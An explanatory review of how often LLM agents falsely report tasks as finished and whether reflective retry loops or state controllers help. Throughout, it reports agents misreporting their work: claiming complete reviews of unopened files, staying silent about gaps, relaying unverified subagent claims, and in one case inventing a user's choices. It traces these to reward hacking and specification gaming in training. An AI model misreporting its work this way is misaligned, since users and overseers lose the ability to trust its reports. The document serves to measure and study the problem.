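# Self-reflection and explicit state control in LLM agents: do they reduce false claims of success?

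## What is a false claim of success, and what are the two proposed remedies?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. People now give agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or changing an airline booking, and later read a short report on the work. If nobody watched the agent work, most of what people know about what it did comes from that report.

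A *false success claim* is an agent's report that a task is done when an independent test of the result, or the record of the agent's actions, shows that it is not. Papers also call this false success, fabrication or overclaiming. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a typical case in which an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of this. A crash or a refusal would have prompted the customer to try again, but a customer who believes the agent's confident message waits for money that never arrives.

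Developers often use one of two designs to make agents more reliable. In a *reflective retry loop*, the agent criticises its own attempt and tries again. In a *state controller*, an ordinary program moves the agent through fixed stages. Both came out of work on getting agents to complete more tasks correctly. This is a different aim from making their reports accurate, because an agent can finish more tasks and still describe the unfinished ones as finished.

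### A date parser that is almost right

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a date parser, a function that accepts dates in three formats (2025-03-14, 14/03/2025 and 14 March 2025) and rejects dates that do not exist.

The language model can only write text. The *harness*, the program around the model, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. To use the computer, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command". The harness executes the request and adds the output to the next prompt. In this run, the model lists the project's files, writes the parser, writes three tests and runs them. Each test checks one of the formats with a valid date and a date with a 32nd day. All three pass, and the model writes a last message reporting that the parser is finished and all tests pass. The messages, tool calls and tool results make up the *trajectory*, the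 full record of the run.

The parser wrongly accepts 29 February 2025 because its table of month lengths gives February 29 days in every year. None of the agent's tests covers that date. Researchers who study agents use a *held-out check* for such cases, a test of the result that the agent never sees. This one includes 29 February in a non-leap year, and the parser fails it.

All the agent's tests passed, as it said, but it was wrong to say the parser was finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes an agent's claim from the outcome. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

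A held-out check is a program that somebody wrote, and it can be wrong. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and rejected roughly a third of those tasks as broken rather than difficult. In one software task, the check required log-message formats that the instructions never specified, so a correct solution would fail. An agent that truthfully reported success on that task would be counted as making a false claim.

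### Four ways a run can end

Whether the agent claimed to be done and whether the task was really done are separate facts, which gives four outcomes.

| | Really done | Not really done |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed done** | True success | False success claim |
| **Did not claim done** | Underclaim | Honest stop |

The date-parser run ended in a false claim of success. If the month table had been correct, the run would have been a true success, even with the same three tests and closing message. If the agent had noticed the leap-year problem, failed to fix it and told the user so, the run would have been an honest stop.

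*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) sorts runs into these four outcomes. In a small pilot of the paper's own controller, two of the four runs were underclaims. In both, the code passed the held-out check, but a 15-minute deadline expired before the controller ran its own final test, so it never declared the task done.

Some researchers classify silent runs differently. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, uses "underclaim" only for an agent that reports that a successful attempt failed. It counts runs that hit a budget limit separately as missing claims, because it is unknown what the agent would have concluded.

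Researchers also have to choose what counts as claiming success. The claim can be a sentence to the user, a field in a database or the program exiting without an error. Advani studied agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where a finishing agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, even if the task had failed. Advani excluded those two, reasoning that a signal that never varies can't be used to measure the agent's own assessment. That is fair if the subject is self-assessment, but a user who relied on the status field would still have been misled when those agents failed.

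### Two rates

The *false-claim rate* is the number of false success claims divided by all runs. The *false share of claims* is the same number divided by all success claims, true and false. A simple identity connects them:

false-claim rate = (success claims ÷ all runs) × false share of claims

The first factor is a loophole because an agent can lower its false-claim rate by claiming success less often, without improving its work or its judgement. The invented counts below show this for three agents with 100 runs each. Their work is equally good, with 65 correct results and 35 wrong ones per agent.

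| | Original agent | Quieter agent | Better-checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| False success claims | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Underclaims | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Honest stops | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| **False-claim rate** | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| **False share of claims** | 25% | 25% | 7.7% |

The false-claim rate does not distinguish the quieter agent from the better-checking agent. The quieter agent is the original agent, except that it withholds three quarters of its claims at random. This lowers its false-claim rate from 20% to 5%, but the same share of the claims it still makes is false. The better-checking agent also reaches 5%, by catching 15 of its 20 bad results while still reporting all 60 good ones.

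The rate that matters depends on how someone uses the agent. Someone with a single report of success needs the false share, which is the chance that the report is wrong. Someone who runs an agent overnight on a hundred tasks and ships whatever it marks as done may care more about the false-claim rate, which measures how many bad results get through.

An agent can also get a low false share by rarely claiming success. If it claims success only on the ten easiest tasks and gets all ten right, it has a false share of zero but 55 underclaims. Either rate means little without the number of true successes.

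Papers divide the number of false claims by different totals, which alone means their percentages often can't be compared. Deng divides by all runs. Advani mostly divides by failed runs, which gives the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. In the invented table, this share is 57% for the original agent and 14% for each of the others, so an agent can also lower this figure merely by making no claim.

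### Unverified, false and deceptive claims

An *unverified claim* is a claim of success for which the agent gathered no adequate evidence, whether or not the claim is true. If the agent had written a correct date parser and announced that it was finished without running anything, its claim would have been unverified but true. In the actual run, the agent did check its work, but the check was weak and led it to make a false claim.

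Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions. They distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and note that going beyond the evidence "does not by itself establish factual falsity".

An agent can have plenty of evidence and still claim success falsely, because the evidence doesn't show that the user's task is done. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the user's pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. In another session, a plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used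 a mock client in place of the real services. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, and the plugin hung on the next try.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) measured how often wrong code passed an agent's own tests. The agent wrote up to six tests for its code and submitted the code once they passed. Of the solutions that passed, 16.3% were wrong on one set of Python exercises and 1.4% on another. If an agent claims success whenever its own tests pass, these percentages are the share of its claims that are false. The models are long out of date, but the tenfold gap is a reason not to quote a single figure for how reliable an agent's tests are.

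People can disagree about how much evidence is adequate. One agent reported that installing some packages had generated a file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file, but their automatic detector flagged it. Both readings are defensible, and the number of claims counted as unverified depends on which one is used.

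The agent's report on the date parser looks inaccurate rather than dishonest, because nothing in the trajectory suggests that the agent believed its parser was broken. A liar believes the statement is false and typically means to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty, which is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, which is whether its beliefs match the facts. If one of the three tests had failed and the agent had reported three passes, it would be reasonable to suspect dishonesty, though the trajectory still might not show whether the agent had misread the output or knowingly misreported it.

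In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, for example by claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition "requires no inference about intent". It also doesn't depend on whether the work is correct, so an agent could fix a bug correctly and still overclaim about how many files it reviewed.

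Smyth and colleagues also distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, sycophancy and strategic deception. Researchers judge hallucination against the input or general knowledge, whereas the evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's own tool records. Sycophancy means echoing a view the user has expressed. Studies of strategic deception give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, but Smyth and colleagues gave their agents neither.

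Leaving intent out of the definition makes the measurement practical, because a program can compare a report with a list of tool calls but cannot determine a motive from either. However, this groups careless agents with deceitful ones, and the two may need different fixes. A better test helps an agent that misjudged its work, but an agent trying to look successful might find a way to pass the test without completing the task.

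### The plain loop and the two remedies

The usual baseline is the plain agent loop from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model alternates between thoughts, which are notes to itself that change nothing outside its own context, and actions, each of which returns an observation. In the Wikipedia question-answering tasks, it had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase, and finish with an answer. The model therefore decides when to finish. Current products work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent keeps going until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. The date-parser run used a plain loop, so nothing checked the model's opinion that the parser worked before it reached the user.

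In Shinn and colleagues' version of the reflective retry loop, an evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short lesson, which is stored in memory for the next attempt. The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out. It was designed to help agents that could not recover from their own mistakes, such as one in a text-based household game that continues for many steps as if it were holding an object it does not have. If one of the date parser's tests had failed, a retry might well have fixed the code. But all three passed, so an evaluator that relied on them would have accepted the first attempt with its bug.

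A state controller sets the order of work instead of leaving it to the model. It stores the current stage of the task as explicit data and fixes which moves between stages are allowed. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that it is unrealistic to expect models always to judge their own progress correctly. For database questions, its controller leads the model through inspecting the tables, writing a query and verifying the answer, with a separate state for errors. The rule for moving on can be program code or another judgement by a model. A controller for the date parser could block the move out of the testing stage until some tests had run, which would prevent a claim of success made without any testing. It would stop the claim about this parser only if someone had included 29 February in the tests.

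Deng objects that reflection makes an agent try harder and a state machine gives it structure, but neither limits what the agent may claim at the end. Deng was arguing for a rival design, but the original evaluations support the objection. Wu and colleagues scored their state-machine controller on success rate, failed commands, number of turns and cost in database and command-line tasks. Shinn and colleagues scored their reflection method mainly on tasks solved. Their figures on misleading tests are the closest either paper comes to counting false claims.

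## How often do agents report success they have not achieved?

In 2026, several research groups directly counted false claims in simulated customer service, long file reviews and logs of real programming work. Their main figures range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of that variation comes from the groups counting different things and dividing by different totals.

### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

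Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 616 (36%) of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The failures came from 9,876 runs on the benchmark's public leaderboard, by agents using models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program marked a run as failed if the final state of the system didn't match the state the task called for. Advani then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as claims of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as honest failures. There were 753 honest failures (44%), and the other 361 messages matched both lists of phrases or neither. Hand labels for 200 of the sorted messages agreed with the phrase lists in 91.5% of cases.

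The share of failures that ended in a success claim was 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system. A customer who sees that the phone still doesn't work can object before the conversation ends, and the agent then has to fix the fault or admit failure. The telecom agents also failed half as often, in 11% of runs rather than 22%. Advani offers independent checking only as a hypothesis for the lower share, because the 3% amounts to 15 runs in a single domain whose tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

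The rate also varied by model. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so in 79%. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking made a false claim, it typically wrote in its reasoning that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This is one model on one benchmark, but it shows that a model can reason at length without checking the result.

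In AppWorld, where agents write their own verdict into a status field, they reported "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. The share varied by app, from 65% for Amazon tasks to 95% for Spotify tasks. Advani suggests that a missing order or payment is harder to overlook than a failure in a task that mostly involves looking things up.

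### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Some of the customer-service tasks may have been too hard for the agents that failed them. Smyth and colleagues gave agents work that was long but feasible. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files for a task fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to report how it scoped its review. Twelve models made 20 attempts at each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

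A program searched the tool records and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appears in no other file. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared the agent's report in each of these runs with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, so by their definition 80.4% of the 774 reports were misleading.

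The ranking of models changes if failing to mention that a review is incomplete also counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but in another 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made the explicit claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and was never silent in the rest. Its total misleading share is therefore 59%, the lowest of the twelve models, compared with 76% for Grok-4.6.

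More capable models read more files, but they were not consistently more likely to disclose the ones they skipped. Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 touched every file in 25, 39 and 47 of their 100 runs, respectively. Of their incomplete runs, 83%, 59% and 75% ended in misleading reports. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the share was between 90% and 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced fewer misleading reports than GPT-5.6 Luna (56 per 100 runs compared with 75), but only because Sol left fewer reviews unfinished.

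Smyth and colleagues found a similar result when they tested subagents, helpers that do part of the work and report back to the main agent. They ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the rest. Both model families completed more reviews when subagents were required. Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, however, the misleading share rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Some of the rise may be a selection effect, since subagents may complete the easier reviews and leave the harder ones unfinished. The main agent may also rely too heavily on their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card (a published assessment of a model) for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

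Agents that skipped files missed more defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of them, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that there was more to check.

These rates come from demanding review tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. However, their rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the text, and the researchers do not count a claim of a thorough review in those runs as false.

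### Reports from real programming work

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions and compared its claims with the record of the work up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained two or more.

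Not all of these are false claims of success. To classify them, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They found four categories, and a few claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10. |
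| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all results, but the interface still requested 100. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent said that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run that had one. |

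Agents overstated success in three ways. In 110 claims, the agent said a job was complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it said the code handled a condition that it did not, as with the date parser and 29 February. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit or a narrow test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

This category's true share is probably lower than 69.3%, because the set of 339 includes only claims that someone challenged. A user who tries a feature and sees it fail will complain, while a user who reads a plausible but wrong explanation of a bug may never find out.

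Once a user objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes. The median time was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. Yang and colleagues counted only the time the agent spent responding and running commands, not the time users spent reading, testing and typing before each message.

In a larger but coarser study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including sessions from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 that passed a second check. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of these episodes. Only violations of a developer's explicit constraints (38%) and misread intentions (27%) were more common. That is about 18 episodes of inaccurate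 self-reporting per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. The count omits false claims that developers believed or fixed without comment.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. Agents did not necessarily make more false claims. The share would also have grown if false claims had declined more slowly than faulty code and wrong diagnoses, which became a smaller part of the total. The rise was also not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone.

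*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also used SWE-chat, but found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions. A language model judged the sessions, and a second model tried to refute every case flagged as severe. Overselling counted as severe if the agent misled the user blatantly or with serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file of agreed decisions and presented a summary of them. In another case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not see without logging in. This was counted as overselling, but not as severe.

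AI laboratories have started to track this behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues do not give rates from these cards, so their account confirms that the problem exists but does not show how common it is.

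The cards may also understate the problem for some users. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as much more prone to overselling than their system cards had led the author to expect. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual use of the models, on very hard tasks with long unattended runs and results that are difficult to check. The essay's evidence on this point is one researcher's impressions rather than a count of cases.

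### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The groups differ in what they treated as a bad report and in the total they divided by.

| Source | Figure | What counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | 36% | Last message claims success | Failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | 76% | Status field reads "success" | Failed runs with a status |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80% | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete runs |
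| Yang and colleagues | 37% | At least one false or unsupported claim of any kind | Reports |
| Tang and colleagues | 23% | Misreported status of the work | Episodes of developer pushback |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 1.8% | Severe overselling | Sessions |

Where counts are available, the rates can be compared as shares of all runs. Advani's 616 false success claims make up 6% of all tau2-bench runs, because most runs succeeded, while the 622 misleading reports in OverclaimBench make up 55% of all runs. This gap does not reflect a difference in honesty alone, since Smyth and colleagues chose tasks for OverclaimBench that agents tend to leave unfinished.

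The total used to calculate the rate of false claims can change how two agents compare on the same tasks. *CodeActionBench* gives enough detail to divide the same false claims by three different totals. Each agent made 75 attempts at simulated robot tasks, and a hidden program judged the outcome of each attempt.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
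|---|---|---|---|
| False success claims | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of failed runs | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| Share of all runs | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| Share of success claims | 5% | 27% | 27% |

Opus 5 falsely claimed success in a smaller share of its failed runs in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness. The share was lower because more of the failed runs in Claude Code hit a time or tool limit before the agent could report anything (18, against 11). In both harnesses, 27% of Opus 5's success claims were false.

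The measured rate of false claims also depends on what the claims are checked against. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new agents from written requirements, then tested the new agents on cases the builders had not seen. The new agents scored an average of 11 out of 100, but only 6 of the builders' 42 final reports made a claim that contradicted the builder's own records.

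Much of this contrast arises because the builders could see only two practice cases. Eleven products scored at least 90 on those but averaged 10 on the hidden ones. If a builder had called such a product finished, its records would have supported the claim. Smyth and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, compare reports with the agent's records, whereas Advani and *CodeActionBench* compare them with the real outcome. Comparing reports with records can catch an agent that misreports what it saw, but not one that makes a false claim because it saw too little.

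### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation for false claims of success is the way agents are trained. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish an agent that read fifty files from one that only claimed to, it rewards both equally. An agent that admits skipping ten files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all.

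Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could lead agents to report success they have not achieved. Agents may learn to satisfy graders that are easy to convince, which is called specification gaming. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report. Training then does not favour doing the work over saying that it is done, and the difference appears only on longer tasks. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Graders that inspect the full trajectory would help with the first problem, but the second would also require training tasks that agents sometimes fail to finish.

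Smyth and colleagues did not test whether either process caused the overclaiming they measured. The support comes from related work that they and Yang and colleagues cite:

- Højmark and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.
- OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.
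- In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

The Qwen-AgentWorld result shows the proposed mechanism most directly, though in a simulator and not in an agent reporting on its own work.

OpenAI tried to reduce false claims of success by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding models for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones. Or the training may have helped, but nobody tested a version of GPT-5.6 without it, so it is unknown whether the rate would otherwise have been higher.

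A related explanation is that finishing a long task takes much more work than claiming to have finished it. If so, false claims should become more common as tasks get harder or longer. Some evidence supports this. Smyth and colleagues needed large file collections to produce the behaviour reliably, and they cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was more common on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, agents claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and in 70% on the hardest. The amount of unfinished work also did not seem to affect the reports in OverclaimBench, where agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The subagent experiment is the closest to a test of this explanation, because delegation divides the reading among agents. Delegation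 led to more complete reviews and fewer explicit false claims overall, but about half of the reviews that remained incomplete still included an explicit false claim.

Agents may also have learned to stop too early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to quit while they still had time, and in which agents left much of their tool-call allowance unused. Redwood Research observed that Opus 4.5 often declared large tasks finished just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop later, but still well short of the limit. One guess in Redwood's essay is that training penalised runs that went on too long. The files in OverclaimBench fitted into the context window, so lack of space cannot be the whole explanation.

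Early stopping explains why work is incomplete, but not why an agent leaves this out of its report, since an agent that stops early can say so. In *CodeActionBench*, agents cut off by a limit usually made no claim at all. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 69 of its 75 attempts that way.

Poor judgement alone can explain some false claims. An agent may run a narrow test and believe the result, as a person might, and many of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe look like this. Poor judgement explains the OverclaimBench results less well, because the agent's own records showed which files it had opened. Similarly, when Redwood Research asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

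## How does a self-reflective retry loop work?

In a reflective retry loop, the harness gets a verdict on every attempt, so the user does not have to ask whether the work is complete.

### The steps of Reflexion

Reflexion, a retry loop designed by Shinn and colleagues, has three roles, and one language model can fill all of them under different prompts. The *actor* attempts the task. The *evaluator*, which can also be an ordinary program, scores the attempt. The *self-reflection model* reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short lesson, which the harness saves and adds to the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change, so the actor learns from a failure only through the saved lesson.

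In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
lessons = []
repeat up to max_attempts times:
    trajectory, result = actor(task, lessons)
    verdict = evaluator(task, trajectory, result)
    if verdict is "pass":
        return result
    lesson = reflect(task, trajectory, verdict, lessons)
    lessons = the most recent 1 to 3 of (lessons + lesson)
return result
```

One of the original household tasks shows the kind of failure the loop was meant to fix. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. The simulator returned the error message "Nothing happens", but the agent repeated the command, and the attempt failed.

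In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have found the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, still took the mug first, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The useful part of the reflection seems to have been the lamp's location, not the diagnosis about search order.

The evaluator differed by task. For the household tasks, Shinn and colleagues tried both a language model and a simple rule, which triggered a reflection if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. For Wikipedia questions, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For code, the evaluator was a set of tests the agent wrote itself.

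Researchers still use much the same design. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets two attempts at a physics puzzle. If the first attempt fails, a separate call to the model produces a reflection of at most five sentences. The harness cuts long observations down to their first and last 300 characters before the model reads them, so the detail that explains a failure may be missing.

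### The date parser in two rounds

Suppose the date parser has the leap-year bug and a second bug that makes it read 14/03/2025 with the month first. The agent has written the same three tests as before, none of which covers 29 February.

In the first round, the test for the slashed format fails because the parser rejects 14 as a month. The harness prompts the model for a lesson, and the model writes, "The slashed format puts the day first, but my code reads the month first. Swap the two fields." In the second round, the actor reads the task and the lesson and swaps the fields. All three tests pass, so the harness accepts the parser, and the agent reports that it is finished.

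The loop fixed a real bug that a test had exposed, but the model reflected only on that bug. The parser still accepts 29 February 2025, so the report is a false claim of success.

A faulty test can also make good code worse. If the agent had written a test that required the parser to reject 29 February 2024, which is a real date, a correct parser would have failed it. The model might then have changed the parser to give February 28 days in every year.

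### Who judges the attempt

Other loops differ from Reflexion mainly in where the verdict comes from. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside signal. One model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with its earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. The loop stops when the model's own feedback includes a stop signal or when it reaches a round limit, which was at most four in the experiments.

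Self-Refine helped most where a draft had visible gaps. GPT-4's score for writing sentences that include 20 to 30 required concepts rose from 15% to 45%. Its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the feedback rarely gave it anything to correct.

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model looks up its answer with a search engine or runs its program in a code interpreter, then writes a critique based on the output. On one set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT answered 51.8% correctly at first, 55.2% after criticising its answers without search and 62.0% after doing so with search. The model still decides whether the tool's output supports its answer.

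*Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) has the agent reflect during the run, before it delivers its code. The model first labels a piece of code SAFE or UNSAFE. Safe code goes through without further reflection. For unsafe code, the harness retrieves similar past repairs and security guidelines, the model writes a fix, and the harness checks that the fix compiles.

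With this module, the share of compiling programs in which a security scanner found no vulnerability rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points across the four models tested. The share that produced the right output rose for two models and fell for the other two, with the largest fall, from 86.7% to 80.1%, for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The model's verdict covered only security, so a SAFE label was no evidence that the program produced the right output.

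| Loop | Who or what judges the attempt | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, code | Tests written by the agent | The tests pass, or attempts run out |
| Reflexion, Wikipedia questions | A comparison with the correct answer | The answers match, or three attempts in a row fail |
| Reflexion, household tasks | A fixed rule or a language model | The simulator signals completion, or attempts run out |
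| Self-Refine | The same model | The model's stop signal, or a round limit |
| CRITIC | The same model, after using a tool | A critique that finds no error, or a round limit |
| Reflection-Driven Control | The same model | A SAFE label, or a fix that compiles |

The Wikipedia version of Reflexion shows what reflection can do when the evaluator is almost perfect. Users normally don't have such an evaluator because it relies on the correct answer, and someone who already has that answer doesn't need the agent.

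### What the agent may say when it stops

The Reflexion algorithm returns only the result, whether the evaluator has accepted it or the attempts have run out. The harness has the evaluator's verdict then and could attach it to the report, but the algorithm does not require this. If a model writes the closing message, the loop does not prevent it from claiming success after the last attempt has failed.

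CRITIC's algorithm can also return an answer it hasn't checked. Each round checks the current answer and then rewrites it if necessary, so when the rounds run out, the last rewrite goes unchecked. An agent that presented this rewrite as a finished answer would be making an unverified claim.

A weak evaluator offers little protection against false claims of success. Shinn and colleagues note that when wrong code passes the agent's tests, the agent will "prematurely report an invalid submission". They preferred tests that err by failing correct code, because the agent may still recognise that the test is faulty and leave the code alone.

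### The original coding results

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with GPT-4 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, in Python and Rust. The table compares a single attempt with Reflexion. It also shows how often the agent's own tests passed incorrect code and how often they failed correct code.

| Exercises | Solved in a single attempt | Solved with Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed them |
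|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Reflexion became famous for scoring 91% on HumanEval, but on MBPP in Python it scored 77%, lower than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs that passed the agent's tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of such programs was about the same on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion helped. Accepting a wrong first attempt also can't push the score below that of a single attempt, which would have submitted the same program. The drop must have come from correct programs that failed a faulty test and got worse in revision, or from random variation between runs. Most of the programs that failed the agent's tests on MBPP in Python were correct,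 so there were many chances for revision to break a correct program.

Shinn and colleagues also tried removing parts of the loop on the 50 hard Rust exercises. The agent solved 60% with tests but no written reflection, the same as in a single attempt, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Only the combination improved on a single attempt, though the best and worst results differ by just eight exercises.

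Comparing Reflexion with a single attempt favours Reflexion, because an agent that can try several times will solve more exercises than one that tries once, even if it learns nothing between attempts. A fairer comparison gives both agents the same number of attempts, or lets them generate the same amount of text.

### Reflection against plain retries

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this comparison on 378 Python exercises with small coding models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight retries after a failure. In a plain retry, the prompt contained only the original task. The other three conditions added the failed program and either a bare notice that it was wrong, the test output, or the test output with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before trying again.

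Plain retries worked best with the two smaller models. The 1.5-billion model solved 74.9% of the exercises with plain retries and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. With the largest model, reflection reached 82.8% and plain retries 82.0%, a statistical tie. Reflection used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens (the units of text that a model generates) as plain retries. The real test output helped no more than the bare notice.

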